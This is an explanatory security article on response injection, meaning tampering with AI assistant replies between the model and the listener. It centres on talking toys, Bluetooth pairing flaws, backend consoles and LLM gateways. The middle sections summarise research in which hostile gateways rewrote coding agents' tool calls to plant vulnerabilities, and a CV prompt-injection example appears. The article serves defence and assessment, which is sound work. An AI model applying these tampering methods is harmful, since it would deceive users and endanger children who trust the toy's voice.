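# Protecting what an AI assistant says from tampering by third parties

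## The route of a reply and the points where it can be changed

An AI assistant answers people in ordinary language, or carries out tasks for them, using a large language model, which is software trained on a great deal of text. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, usually in the data centre of a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The reply then travels through other computers, often belonging to other companies, before a person hears or reads it or a program acts on it. This whole route is the assistant's output channel. Someone who controls a computer along it can often replace the reply with one that appears to come from the assistant, and the recipient has no ordinary way to notice.

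Response injection means changing, replacing or adding to a reply after the model has produced it, or putting words into the channel that no model produced. How easy that is depends on the reply's route. A talking toy is a good example to follow from start to finish, because speech adds steps at both ends that typed chat doesn't have.

### From the child's question to the model

Suppose a child asks a plush bear why the moon changes shape. A microphone in the bear records the question, and the bear sends the recording over the home Wi-Fi, or over Bluetooth to an app on a parent's phone, which passes it on. According to the toy fair Spielwarenmesse's *AI toys monitor children with technology from Microsoft, OpenAI and Epic Games*, Curio's soft toys use Wi-Fi to send the child's request to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an OpenAI model answers it. Futurism reported that Curio's privacy policy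 also names Perplexity AI and a platform that verifies parents, so a short public description of a route may leave out some of the parties.

A hop is one stretch of the route between two computers. The first hop is open to anyone within radio range if the maker has neither encrypted it nor made the toy check who is connecting, which is why strangers could talk through the doll My Friend Cayla. If replies are encrypted all the way between the maker's server and the toy, neither the neighbours nor the home router can read or rewrite them, though the router can still delay or drop them. A phone app that decrypts replies before passing them along can read and rewrite them, and so can anyone who controls the phone.

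The recording next reaches the backend, meaning the servers, databases and staff consoles the company uses to run its assistant. Toy companies hire contractors to transcribe recordings, and the contractors' data protection varies, according to *You've Got A Friend In Me* (2025), an article in a University of Michigan journal. Such a contractor can read everything the child says. It never handles the reply, but it could influence it by changing the question in the transcript.

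The backend then builds the prompt, the text that the model will answer. Bondu's backend included the child's profile and earlier conversations, as Thacker (2026) reported in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* after getting into the company's staff console. FoloToy, a toy maker, lets owners run the server themselves, and its *Getting Started* manual lists seven services for speech recognition, nineteen for the language model and nine for the voice. A separate file holds the instructions for each character the toy can play. Its settings override the general ones, so an assessor who reads only the general file could name the wrong model provider. According to FoloToy's *Using Your Own API*, any service that copies the format of OpenAI's interface can replace the listed ones. Someone who can edit two text files can choose which model answers, what character it plays and whose voice speaks, without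 touching the toy or the model.

A gateway, also called a router, proxy or relay, may sit between the backend and the model. It forwards requests to one or more model providers and returns their replies. Developers use gateways to save money or to switch models without rewriting their application. A gateway can read and alter every request and reply. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu et al., 2026) tested 428 gateways and found that nine put malicious code into replies. Large installations add more parts. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) lists software that inserts default settings or policy text, and programs that keep logs.

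The model provider, at the end of the route, reads the prompt and generates the reply. It could also change the reply, and no later check would catch this because nobody outside the provider has an earlier version to compare it with.

### The way back to the loudspeaker

The reply returns through the gateway to the backend, where the company may deliberately change it. Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* (2023) describes this arrangement in a robot for children aged five to ten. Google's cloud service transcribed the child's speech, and the maker's own software tried to answer. If that software failed, some of the transcript went to OpenAI, and the maker filtered OpenAI's answer before Moxie spoke it. Parents would presumably want that filter, which can remove swear words, but an intruder on the maker's servers could insert them at the same point.

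Text then has to become sound. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a chain of speech-to-text, the assistant and text-to-speech, for developers who want to inspect or transform the text between stages. LiveKit, a platform for building voice applications, calls this chain the right default for most production agents. A developer can instead use a single model that takes in and produces speech. This removes the separate speech services and the text stage, where a company can most easily check the words before the child hears them.

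The speech steps can run in the user's browser instead of on a server. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a research system with which young children design talking toys. Its backend handles the conversation, the model calls and the storage, while the web browser recognises the child's speech and speaks the answer. The reply therefore travels from the backend to the browser as text, and whoever controls the browser controls what the child hears.

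The last point is the toy's own software, which determines what the loudspeaker plays. Anyone who can install new software on the toy, for instance through the maker's update service, controls what it says from then on, regardless of what the model sends. Curio lets parents read transcripts in an app, but if a maker saves the text at the backend, the transcript won't show changes made on the last hop or inside the toy.

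### Four causes of a bad reply

A parent who hears the bear say something vile cannot tell from the words alone what went wrong. Response injection is one possible cause, and an assessor has to distinguish it from the others because the remedies differ.

Prompt injection means getting a model to produce a bad reply by planting instructions in what it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. If the trick works, the model itself writes the bad reply and the channel delivers it unchanged. In response injection, the model's reply may have been good before it was altered. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that a gateway that edits replies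 does not need to get the provider to generate anything harmful.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, since a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The outlook for response injection is better because people have long used cryptography to detect messages altered in transit. A gateway may also add instructions to a request on its way to the model, which then writes the bad reply itself. That counts as prompt injection even though it happens in the channel, and a check that covers only the reply will miss it.

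A model can also give bad replies without an attacker. The American non-profit Common Sense Media tested three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and rated 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). OpenAI suspended the maker of Kumma, a talking bear, over questionable advice to minors, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Neither case involved any reported tampering, and a perfectly secure output channel would have delivered the same replies.

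Finally, a fake app copies an assistant's name and appearance but has no connection to it. Because the fake app leaves the genuine channel untouched, protecting that channel does not help someone who has installed the fake. Dealing with fake apps is the job of app stores.

Distinguishing response injection from a fault in the model requires comparing the reply the provider produced with the reply that arrived. People treat the two as the same on a direct connection. Fu and colleagues recorded them separately, along with the action that followed.

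### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The common method SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the reply produces a completely different hash. A hash alone doesn't prevent tampering, because an attacker who changes the reply can compute a new hash to go with it.

A digital signature deals with that. The signing party, or issuer, has a key pair: two mathematically linked numbers, one secret and one public. Only the secret key can make signatures. The public key can check them, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from it. For a reply $m$, the issuer computes the hash $H(m)$ and then the signature

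$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{secret key}, H(m)).$$

The verifier receives a reply $m'$ together with the signature $s$. It computes $H(m')$ and uses the public key to test whether $s$ is a valid signature for that hash. If anyone has altered the reply, so that $m'$ differs from $m$, the test fails. The attacker can't make a valid signature for the altered reply without the secret key.

Guan's AEX proposes attaching signatures of this sort to the replies of language-model services, and it includes an unusually frank list of what a valid signature leaves open. The reply may still be false, the company may have added a hidden prompt, and the signature doesn't establish which version of a model produced the reply. If the issuer is dishonest, or the verifier trusts the wrong issuer's key, the check establishes only that this particular issuer signed.

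### Why TLS protects only one hop at a time

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the encryption behind "https" web addresses. When a toy connects to a server, the server presents a certificate containing its name and public key, signed by an organisation that the toy's software already trusts. The server then proves that it holds the matching secret key. Both sides agree on a temporary shared key and use it to encrypt and check everything they send. An eavesdropper sees scrambled data, and if someone alters the data in transit, the receiving end detects it.

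*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), an internet standard for signing web messages, explains that TLS's guarantees apply only within a single connection, and that the path between two programs may consist of several.

In the bear example, suppose the system uses a gateway and an outside voice service. The reply travels over one TLS connection from the provider to the gateway and a second from the gateway to the backend. The backend sends it to the voice service and receives the sound back over a third, then sends the sound to the bear over a fourth. Even if all four connections work correctly, the reply exists as unencrypted text or sound at the gateway, the backend and the voice service. If any of these sends on something different, the next connection protects the altered version just as it would have protected the original.

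*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) classes a gateway as a machine in the middle by design. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare it with an ordinary network attacker, who would have to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack the route. The gateway's operator doesn't need to do any of these, because users have agreed to let the gateway read their traffic in order to forward it. With today's software, anyone allowed to read the traffic can also rewrite it unnoticed.

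Encrypting the reply from the provider to the device would prevent tampering in between, but then the gateway could not read the fields it needs for forwarding, and a toy maker could not filter the reply. Luo and colleagues propose having the provider sign the important parts of a reply and letting the gateway still read the rest.

Some hops may not even use TLS. In FoloToy's manual, the sample address for a home-made speech-recognition service begins with "http", the unencrypted form. The address is only a placeholder, but users may copy the "http" when they fill in their own.

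### What a changed reply can do

When the listener is a person, tampering is dangerous because they already trust the voice. Common Sense Media warns that children of five and under cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people, and that AI toys sound authoritative even when they are wrong. A third of parents whose children use AI toys were unsure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. The testers examined only the toys' own replies, not tampered ones, so we can only guess how readily a child would believe an intruder. But a four-year-old would probably treat an intruder's words no differently if they came from the same toy in the same voice.

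When a program receives the reply, there may be no person to notice tampering. Luo and colleagues write a reply as $r = (x, c)$, where $x$ is the text that a person reads and $c$ is the tool call, the part that tells a program to do something, such as run a command. A program that guarded against tampering would run $c$ only when $\mathrm{auth}_S(c) = 1$, meaning it had confirmed that the model $S$ produced $c$. Current coding agents, which edit and run software for programmers, skip this check and run any $c$ in the right format.

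To measure the damage, the team built a hostile gateway that changes a single field in a reply and rewords the surrounding text to match. On real bug fixes for Django, a toolkit for building websites, the altered fix passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases. On APPS, a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness. Outside programming, on ASB, a set of security tests for agents that do many kinds of jobs, the gateway misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still succeeded, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection.

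Fu and colleagues ran 400 prepared manipulations against four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra defences, the agents blocked none of them. The researchers add that most people run such agents in a mode that approves each action automatically. Both teams controlled the gateway themselves, so their figures measure what a hostile gateway could do to its users, not how many gateways are hostile.

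### Questions for each attack point

| Attack point | Who can read and alter the reply there | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Local link | Anyone in radio range, if the link has no encryption and no check on who connects; the phone app, if it decrypts the traffic | Can a stranger's phone or laptop connect to the device and make it speak? |
| Backend | The company's staff, its voice contractor, and any intruder with their access | Who can edit the prompts, settings and filters, and what record does an edit leave? |
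| Updates | Whoever can publish software for the device; they need not touch the reply, since they control what the device plays | Does the device check the maker's signature before it installs an update, and who holds the secret key? |
| Gateway | The gateway's operator and anyone who has broken into it | Is there a gateway on the route, who runs it, and how would anyone notice a changed reply? |
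| Provider | The provider and its staff | Does the provider sign its replies, or keep a copy to compare with what arrived? |

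## Securing the link between the device and its surroundings

A talking bear should play sound from only two sources, the parent's phone and the company's server. The server connection is easier to secure. The bear opens it over TLS and plays no other audio from the internet. If the bear accepts no incoming internet connections, a stranger in another country cannot connect to it. The phone connection is harder to secure because the phone has no certificate, and Bluetooth, the short-range radio that many toys use, lets any phone nearby ask for a connection.

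### How a device recognises its owner

Bluetooth's own method is pairing. The phone and the toy each create a key pair and send each other the public half. Each then combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same number:

$$K = f(a, B) = f(b, A)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the secret keys, and $A$ and $B$ are the public ones. Someone who overhears $A$ and $B$ cannot work out $K$, so the two devices can use $K$ to encrypt and check what they send afterwards. If both devices store the resulting key, which engineers call bonding, the owner only has to pair them once, and the phone then reconnects by itself.

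Pairing alone doesn't verify whose phone is connecting to the toy. A stranger's phone can go through the same exchange and get a well-encrypted connection.

One remedy is to require proof of physical presence. The toy accepts a new phone only for a minute or so after someone has held down a button on it or opened the battery compartment, which a person in the street can't do. This works for a toy in a bedroom because only the household can touch it. It fails for a device in a public place, where the proof has to be something a passer-by can't do, such as unlocking the housing.

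Some attackers sit between the two devices during pairing and exchange keys with each side separately. To detect this, both devices can compute a six-digit number from the keys they have seen, and the owner checks that the numbers match. During an attack, they match only by chance, one time in a million. A plush bear has no screen, but it could read the number aloud. Devices without a display often use a mode called Just Works, which skips the comparison. In older versions of low-energy Bluetooth, this mode also builds the key from a default PIN, and Communications of the ACM reports that researchers warn attackers know the default PINs too.

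A maker can also give each unit its own secret. The factory loads a long random number $k$ into the toy and prints the same number as a square barcode on a card in the box, which the parent scans at set-up. The toy then sends the phone a fresh random number $n$, and the phone answers with

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}(k, n),$$

where MAC, a message authentication code, is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. The toy does the same calculation and accepts the phone if the answers agree. Because $n$ changes every time, a recording of an old answer is useless. The secret must differ from unit to unit, or someone who takes one toy apart can get into all of them.

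The same reasoning applies to passwords that people type. A factory password shared by every unit protects none of them once it appears in a manual. ETSI EN 303 645, the European baseline standard for consumer devices, requires passwords to be unique to the device or set by the user.

Each of these measures makes life a little harder for someone:

| Control | What it costs in convenience |
|---|---|
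| Pairing with a stored key | A set-up step for every phone, so the other parent and the grandparents each have to do it. A lost phone means a reset. |
| Proof of physical presence | Somebody must have the device in hand. This is awkward for a camera on a ceiling or a button on a pole. |
| A secret unique to each device | The owner has to keep the card, and a second-hand buyer without it is stuck. The factory has to program and print every unit separately. |
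| A password unique to each device | Nobody can remember it. An organisation with hundreds of devices needs a list, and then has to guard the list. |

Makers have often left out even pairing. Paul Stone of the security firm Context Information Security said in Electronic Specifier's *Not so cuddly* that many Bluetooth Low Energy devices skip it to keep things simple for the user. NCC Group's *A Technical Review of Connected Toy Security* attributes the weak security of toys to production cost and time to market. Toys from 2016 and 2017 support both Stone's explanation and NCC Group's.

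### Toys that accepted any phone

My Friend Cayla, a doll from Genesis Toys, connected to a phone over Bluetooth without any authentication, so it did not check whose phone was connecting. Researchers said that an outsider could therefore listen to the child and talk to the child, according to the BBC's *German parents told to destroy Cayla dolls over hacking fears*. Laughlin's *Safety alert*, an investigation for the British consumer group Which?, credits the work on Cayla to Tim Medin and to Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners. The Norwegian Consumer Council ran its own investigation and filed complaints in 2016 against Cayla and i-Que, a robot from the same maker.

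Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced on 17 February that it had banned the Cayla doll as a covert listening device and, with distributors' help, begun taking such toys off the market. It relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which covers objects that pass for something else and are particularly suited to secretly overhearing or photographing people. The regulator mentioned that a company could use the toy to advertise to a child, but not that strangers could speak through it. Section 90 would not cover a toy with no microphone or camera, however easily a stranger could make it talk. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, went further in *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*, calling for bans on toys that hackers can use to spy on children or to talk to them.

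In its announcement, the Bundesnetzagentur assumed that parents would make sure themselves that the doll posed no risk, a milder position than the order to destroy it that the BBC and Which? both reported. The regulator planned no proceedings against parents and had not asked distributors for buyers' names. Elsewhere the response came mostly from shops. Target and Toys R Us stopped selling the toys, the Consumer Federation of America (2017) reported, while the French authorities demanded information from Genesis.

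The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest found that the i-Que robot's own app connected to any i-Que in range, and that the robot then spoke whatever the app's user typed. The robot used its usual voice, which Laughlin thinks would make a child who had played with it for a while more willing to trust it. Cayla's distributor, Vivid, told the BBC that the examples of hacking were isolated and the work of specialists, which is hard to reconcile with the Stiftung Warentest finding.

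By November 2017 Which? had listed four such toys: i-Que, Furby Connect, CloudPets and Toy-fi Teddy. It warned that almost anyone could speak to a child through them, according to Fortune's *Avoid These 4 Hackable Children's Toys, Consumer Group Says* (2017). Which? asked Context Research to examine the Furby, Hasbro's furry toy that gets new songs and dances through a phone app. The firm reported in *Don't Feed Them After Midnight* (2017) that neither the app nor the toy used authenticated pairing or encryption, so anyone in range could connect while the toy was on, without touching it. The team made a Furby play sound and eye animations that the team had chosen.

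Hasbro replied that an attacker would have to be close by, catch the toy awake, re-engineer it and write new firmware, the software built into the device. But Context had made the Furby speak without new firmware, by altering the files that carry songs and dances. New firmware would have been needed only to turn the toy into a listening device, which the team thought possible but did not manage in the time it had. Hasbro had a better point about the effort, since working out the file format took skill. But someone only has to do that work once, and the team built on what a hobbyist had already published. Context thought Hasbro could add security with ordinary bonding, in which the toy and the phone exchange a key at set-up.

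CloudPets were stuffed animals from Spiral Toys that played voice messages from family and friends. They required no pairing, and in 2017 Stone's team connected to a CloudPets unicorn, uploaded a recording and had the toy play it. They could also switch on its microphone and collect the recording. The maker's exposed database of children's recordings, which came to light the same week, was a separate failure on its servers. Which? then connected to a CloudPets kitten from the street and had it order cat food aloud from an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, in the same room. Amazon pointed out that a shopper has to confirm such an order by saying "yes", but an attacker could make the toy say that too.

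Spiral Toys made no public comment on the Bluetooth flaw in its CloudPets toys. More than a year later, Mozilla and the security firm Cure53 found that the flaw was still there, according to Privacy International's *Amazon withdraws connected toys after researchers find security flaws*. Walmart and Target stopped selling the toys in June 2018, and Amazon followed a day after Mozilla sent it the findings, as CBS News' *Amazon will stop selling connected toy filled with security issues* reported. Tom's Hardware's *Security Concerns Prompt Retailers To Pull CloudPets Toys* noted that nobody had repaired the toys, so those already sold remained vulnerable to anyone nearby.

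Sources differ on how close an attacker must be. Laughlin gives 10 metres as the usual limit, and Electronic Specifier gives 10 to 30. Researchers writing in Communications of the ACM put the typical distance at 30 feet, about 9 metres, but add that the specification allows 300 feet. Laughlin also mentions methods for extending the range, and that someone could search for toys from a vehicle. A builder should assume that the street outside and the flats above and below are within range.

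These were all demonstrations. Vivid said there had been no reports of malicious use of its products, which may well be true. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody misused them, because a toy that can't tell one phone from another can't record whose phone made it speak, and small children are poor witnesses. The same flaw persists in other devices. In January 2026, *Hacking Wheelchairs over Bluetooth* (Schneier, 2026) relayed a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA about powered wheelchairs that let anyone in range pair with them and drive them.

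### Cameras and crosswalks that strangers did use

Ring, Amazon's home security company, sold indoor cameras with a loudspeaker so that owners could talk to people at home. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pointed out in its complaint that Ring's website showed one monitoring children's bedrooms. Intruders did not need to be near the house, because owners reach the camera through an online account and anyone with the password can speak through it.

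According to the FTC, attackers got in by credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from other websites, and by automated guessing. Ring saw several such attacks in 2017 and 2018 but did not introduce multifactor authentication until 2019, and then implemented it badly. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Intruders reached the videos or profiles of about 55,000 US customers and spoke to some of them, though the FTC does not say how many. Good Morning America listed examples from the complaint, including racist slurs at children, curses at women in bed, and death threats. In at least 20 instances, the intruders kept their access for more than a month.

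The FTC announced its complaint in May 2023. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring* reports a proposed payment of $5.8 million and lists what the agency found missing besides the second proof:

- strong passwords, and a check that a new one had not already leaked elsewhere;
- a limit on the rate of guesses;
- warnings to owners about suspicious logins and about two people being logged in at once.

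Ring settled but denied breaking the law. It said it had dealt with the problems before the inquiry began and had made two-step verification mandatory in 2020. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds.

According to the FTC, intruders got into Ring cameras using passwords that customers had chosen themselves and used elsewhere. GeekWire's *Seattle crosswalk hack more mischievous than malicious, but not entirely harmless* instead attributes the break-ins to default passwords. Shipping each camera with a unique password would not have stopped these intruders.

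Many American pedestrian signals have a button that speaks, so that blind people know when to cross. On 12 April 2025, people in three Silicon Valley cities heard these buttons play AI-made imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Default passwords made the tampering possible. Palo Alto found 12 affected intersections and switched the sound off, according to KTVU's *Hacked crosswalk buttons play spoofed voices of tech billionaires*, and The Daily Dot (2025) reported four in Redwood City. A few days later, buttons in Seattle imitated Jeff Bezos. Crosswalk buttons don't carry AI assistants, but a toy that anyone can load with new audio has the same weakness.

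For months the authorities would not say how the crosswalk signals were hacked. Then Hernandez, in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, showed that the state transport department, Caltrans, had never changed the manufacturer's passwords. The evidence came from state emails that the Palo Alto Daily Post had obtained under California's public records law. SFist's *Now We Know How Hackers Reprogrammed Peninsula Crosswalks* (2025) repeated the finding at the end of December. The evidence is strongest for the Menlo Park signals, which Caltrans ran. Redwood City's internal messages suggest the same cause, and Palo Alto declined to explain what had happened there.

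The attacker again had to be close by. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor, told Hernandez's paper that someone would need to stand near the signal with a phone. Older systems keep the audio in a central box that a person has to open by hand, and an older signal in Menlo Park was not tampered with. Opening the box proved physical presence, and wireless maintenance removed that requirement.

The maker, Polara, withdrew its maintenance app from the app stores within 48 hours and later republished it with stricter password rules. The Mountain View Voice reports that it also limited users to two password attempts and let cities turn the wireless connection off. Two guesses at a random four-digit code succeed with probability $2/10{,}000$, or 0.02%, but the limit doesn't help if the city has kept the default password, because the first guess works. Polara maintained that nobody had broken into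 its systems and that the intruders had used "valid credentials", which may be true, since a default password is valid for anyone who knows it.

Redwood City's correspondence shows how a default password can go unchanged. The city manager asked whether staff or contractors were supposed to change it at installation. The city had employed no signal technicians for several years and relied on a maintenance firm. Changing the passwords meant sending someone to every signal, which an official warned would take a while. CBS News' *Denver crosswalks hacked to transmit vulgar anti-Trump messaging* describes a similar hack in March 2026, at two new sets of buttons that were still in their bags and not meant to be in use. The power had come on, and the factory password was easy to find online. A unique factory password for each device would have protected both cities without anyone having to remember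 to change it.

GeekWire's analysis presents the crosswalk hacks as a fairly minor problem, because intruders have to tamper with the devices one at a time, they change only the audio, and a technician can fix it. This is a reasonable account of the scale, but blind pedestrians need the audio to use the crossing, as a spokesperson for Seattle's transport department pointed out in KUOW's *Seattle crosswalks hacked with audio deepfake of Jeff Bezos* (2025). A subtle change to the crossing instructions would have been worse than the fake Bezos message, because it would not have attracted attention online.

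### How an assessor tells that the control is missing

Most signs that this control is missing are visible in ordinary use. The assessor sets up their own device according to the instructions and notes what the app requires. If the device starts working without a button press, a code from the box or a number to compare, it probably cannot distinguish the owner's phone from a neighbour's. The assessor can confirm this with a second phone running the official app. If that phone can also make the device speak without anyone touching the device or approving the phone, the control is absent.

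An assessor can check for a shared default password by comparing two new units. If both arrive with the same password, or if the manual prints it, every unit shares it. For a fleet of devices, the assessor should also ask for a record of who changed each password and when, which Redwood City couldn't have produced. The record should include units in storage or awaiting installation.

A PIN request during set-up doesn't prove that the connection is secure, because the app may ask for a PIN that the device never checks. To find out, a laboratory has to watch the traffic, as Context did with the Furby, and check whether the device refuses a phone it doesn't know. The assessor can ask the maker which pairing mode the device uses, how long it stays open to new phones, and whether a factory reset removes previously paired phones.

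For devices with an online account, Hunton's list can be used almost unchanged, but it should also cover whether two-factor authentication is compulsory. Ring said it had long offered two-factor authentication as an option, but that did not protect customers who never switched it on.

A maker may answer these concerns with a certificate from an outside tester. Hasbro, for example, told Which? that a third party had tested both the Furby and its app. It is more useful to ask what the test covered, and in particular whether anyone tried to connect a phone that did not belong to the owner.

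## Securing the company's servers and staff consoles

A toy that blocks every stranger's phone still plays whatever the company's server sends it. Someone who gets into that server doesn't need to be near the house, and may be able to speak through every toy the company has sold. The company's own staff have the same access as part of their daily work.

A support agent may need to read a conversation to find out why a bear keeps misunderstanding a child, and engineers need to be able to improve the model's instructions. Reading a conversation only shows the agent what one child has already heard, but editing the instructions changes what every child hears next. A company can therefore let a fair number of staff read conversations under supervision, but should let very few edit the instructions. If one console lets anyone who logs in do both, a single stolen password is enough to change what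 the toys say.

### What the backend should check

Staff consoles and phone apps both work by sending requests to the backend. Suppose a user $u$ asks to perform an action $a$, such as reading, on an object $o$, such as one child's transcript. The backend should agree only if

$$\mathrm{known}(u)\ \wedge\ (\mathrm{role}(u),a)\in P\ \wedge\ o\in\mathrm{scope}(u).$$

$\mathrm{known}(u)$ means the user has proved their identity, for example by logging in. $P$ is the company's permission table, a list of which roles may perform which actions. $\mathrm{scope}(u)$ is the set of objects that concern this user, which for a parent means their own children and toys. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". Security engineers call the identity check authentication, and they call the checks on role and scope authorisation.

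The server has to run all of these checks on every request. Checks inside the app don't help much, because anyone can write a program that sends requests the official app would never send.

### The Bondu console

In January 2026, a neighbour of the security researcher Joseph Thacker wanted to know whether the two Bondu toys she had ordered for her children were safe. The toys made a good first impression, with a premium price, a page about safety and a couple of certifications. Thacker's friend Joel joined in and, about half an hour into the work, found a Bondu site with a single button for logging in with Google. The site was the company's main staff console, though it looked like a portal for parents, and it let Joel in with an ordinary Google account. Thacker's own account worked as well.

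Google had confirmed who the two visitors were, so the identity check had worked. Bondu had simply never checked whether they worked for Bondu.

The console showed every conversation children had had with the toy. Thacker mentions tens of thousands of sessions. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*, an entry with an AI-written summary in a public list of AI incidents, gives a figure of more than 50,000 chat logs. The console also showed the children's names and birth dates, the names of relatives, their likes and dislikes, and the goals their parents had set for them. Staff could see each toy's approximate location, its battery level and whether it was awake, and they could reboot it and update its firmware.

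The interface that supplied the children's profiles had a separate fault, which securing the console would not have fixed. Anyone who guessed a profile's identification number could retrieve the profile, because Bondu's backend did not check whether it belonged to that person's child.

Joel wrote to Bondu's support address at 4:43 pm on 10 January. At 5:46 pm he tried the chief executive on LinkedIn, and at 6:44 pm he sent the full report. Bondu took the console offline at 6:54 pm, ten minutes after the report and a little over two hours after the first email. Most of the delay went on finding someone who could act. (The researchers' timeline prints the year as 2025, evidently a slip. The toy used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the researchers chased the company over a weekend: 10 January was a Saturday in 2026 and a Friday the year before.)

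By the next day, Bondu had fixed the login, the profile interface and a few other places its lead engineer found where users could reach database records that weren't theirs. The company also checked the console's access logs and told the researchers that nobody else had got in. This check is fairly good evidence for the console, where an outsider's Google account would stand out among staff logins, but weaker evidence for the profile interface, where a request with a guessed number looks much like a normal one.

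The researchers credited Bondu with some sound design decisions. They reported that the system deleted audio recordings after a set period and offered no way to listen through the microphone or change the toy's output during a live session. If that is right, an intruder could not have made the most obvious attack, typing words for the bear to say. But the researchers investigated only as far as they needed to prove the flaw, so they did not fully test these protections.

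The console's control over firmware was still an indirect way to change what the toy said. If the console could only tell a toy to install Bondu's current release, an intruder could have caused a nuisance. But if it accepted new files, an intruder could have replaced the toy's software, unless the toy checked for the maker's signature. Thacker does not say which was the case.

Bondu then had to answer for its own staff's access. The company said on its website that it strictly limited access to authorised core team members who needed it, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026). Thacker found that the whole team shared customer support work, so the whole team had access. Both statements can be true, so the website's assurance should give parents rather little comfort. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Bondu's chief executive who could see the data in the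 portal, whether the company monitored chats, and whether it limited employees' access. She also asked whether AI tools had helped to build the faulty system, and gave the company until 23 February to reply.

Support staff are a tempting target because their job is to help strangers. In SIM swapping, criminals trick or bribe a phone company's support agents into moving a victim's number to another phone. A toy maker's support agent with write access could be tricked or bribed in the same way.

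### A stranger who claims to be the owner

Ten years before Bondu, the backend of the Fisher-Price Smart Toy, a talking bear with Wi-Fi, failed to check identity properly. It let a visitor claim to be any customer, as Tod Beardsley of the security firm Rapid7 explained in eWeek's *Fisher-Price Smart Teddy Bear Latest IoT Toy Under Hacker Scrutiny* (2016). Beardsley's colleague Mark Stanislav had taken one of the bears apart, according to Hackett's *This Fisher-Price Smart Toy Bear Had Data-Leak Vulnerability* (2016).

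According to the CERT Coordination Center's official warning about the flaw, *Fisher-Price Smart Toy platform allows some unauthenticated web API commands* (2016), someone with their own account could read other children's details, edit some of them, and move a toy to a different account. Rapid7 considered this a way to hijack the bear, since the new "owner" could make it do things the child had not intended. A stranger could therefore gain some control over the toy's behaviour by editing one customer record, without touching its audio or firmware. How much control is less clear, and Rapid7 noted that not all the data could be reached or modified.

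Sphero, which had bought some of the bear's technology, thought Rapid7 had overstated the danger. *Children's Connected Toys* (2016), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, records that Sphero told Senate staff an attacker would also have needed credentials hidden in the toy's software. But Beardsley told eWeek that anyone holding the bear could get complete access to its system, so buying one bear would presumably have been enough to find the credentials.

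Accounts of the repair differ slightly. Fisher-Price and its partner said they fixed the flaw within a week of learning about it. Hackett reports that Rapid7 disclosed it on 8 December 2015 and that Mattel, which owns Fisher-Price, dealt with it by 19 January. The CERT Coordination Center lists Mattel as notified on 6 January, so the earlier report may not have reached anyone who could act on it. Because the fault was on the server, parents did not have to install anything. Mattel said it had no reason to believe anyone had accessed customer information.

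It also took Senate staff some effort to find out who was responsible for the bear's backend. Fisher-Price replied that, under a licence agreement, Smart Toy LLC was entirely responsible for data collection and security. That firm had since gone out of business. To find out who can change the toy's behaviour, an assessor may need to ask a company other than the one named on the box.

### Open databases and open files

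CloudPets, stuffed animals that accepted any nearby phone, also had databases that anyone on the internet could open. Hunt, in *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*, found that the databases had been online without a password since at least 25 December 2016. They held 821,296 user records and references to 2,182,337 voice recordings. Between 30 December and 4 January, three warnings were sent to the company and one to its hosting provider, but none received a response.

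On 7 January somebody deleted both databases and left a ransom demand. Two more demands followed a day later. *CloudPets Data Breach* (2017), the entry on Have I Been Pwned, Hunt's service for looking up leaked accounts, also counts three. The incident was a leak of children's voices, as the newspapers mostly reported, but deleting a database requires write access, so the intruders could also have changed the records.

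Relatives sent messages from an app, as CNN (2017) explained, and the backend kept a list of who could send them to each child. Hunt thought one of the two databases probably served real customers. If so, an intruder could presumably have added a stranger to that list, and the bear would have played the stranger's message as if it came from an approved relative. There is no report that anyone did this, and these intruders wanted money and made their presence known.

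The recordings were stored separately at Amazon, where anyone who knew a file's address could download it without logging in, and the databases contained the addresses. Spiral Toys, the maker, insisted that nobody had stolen any recordings. Hunt agreed that the databases did not contain the audio, but a thief needed only the addresses. He also found that the company had hashed customers' passwords with a good, slow method but allowed passwords of one letter, and its set-up tutorial used "qwe". He recovered many passwords in a short run. Anyone who logged in with one could do whatever the owner could, which would include sending the child a message.

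The two databases were named as test copies but held real families' data, so developers had access to that data too. The larger problem was that the databases were open to the whole internet.

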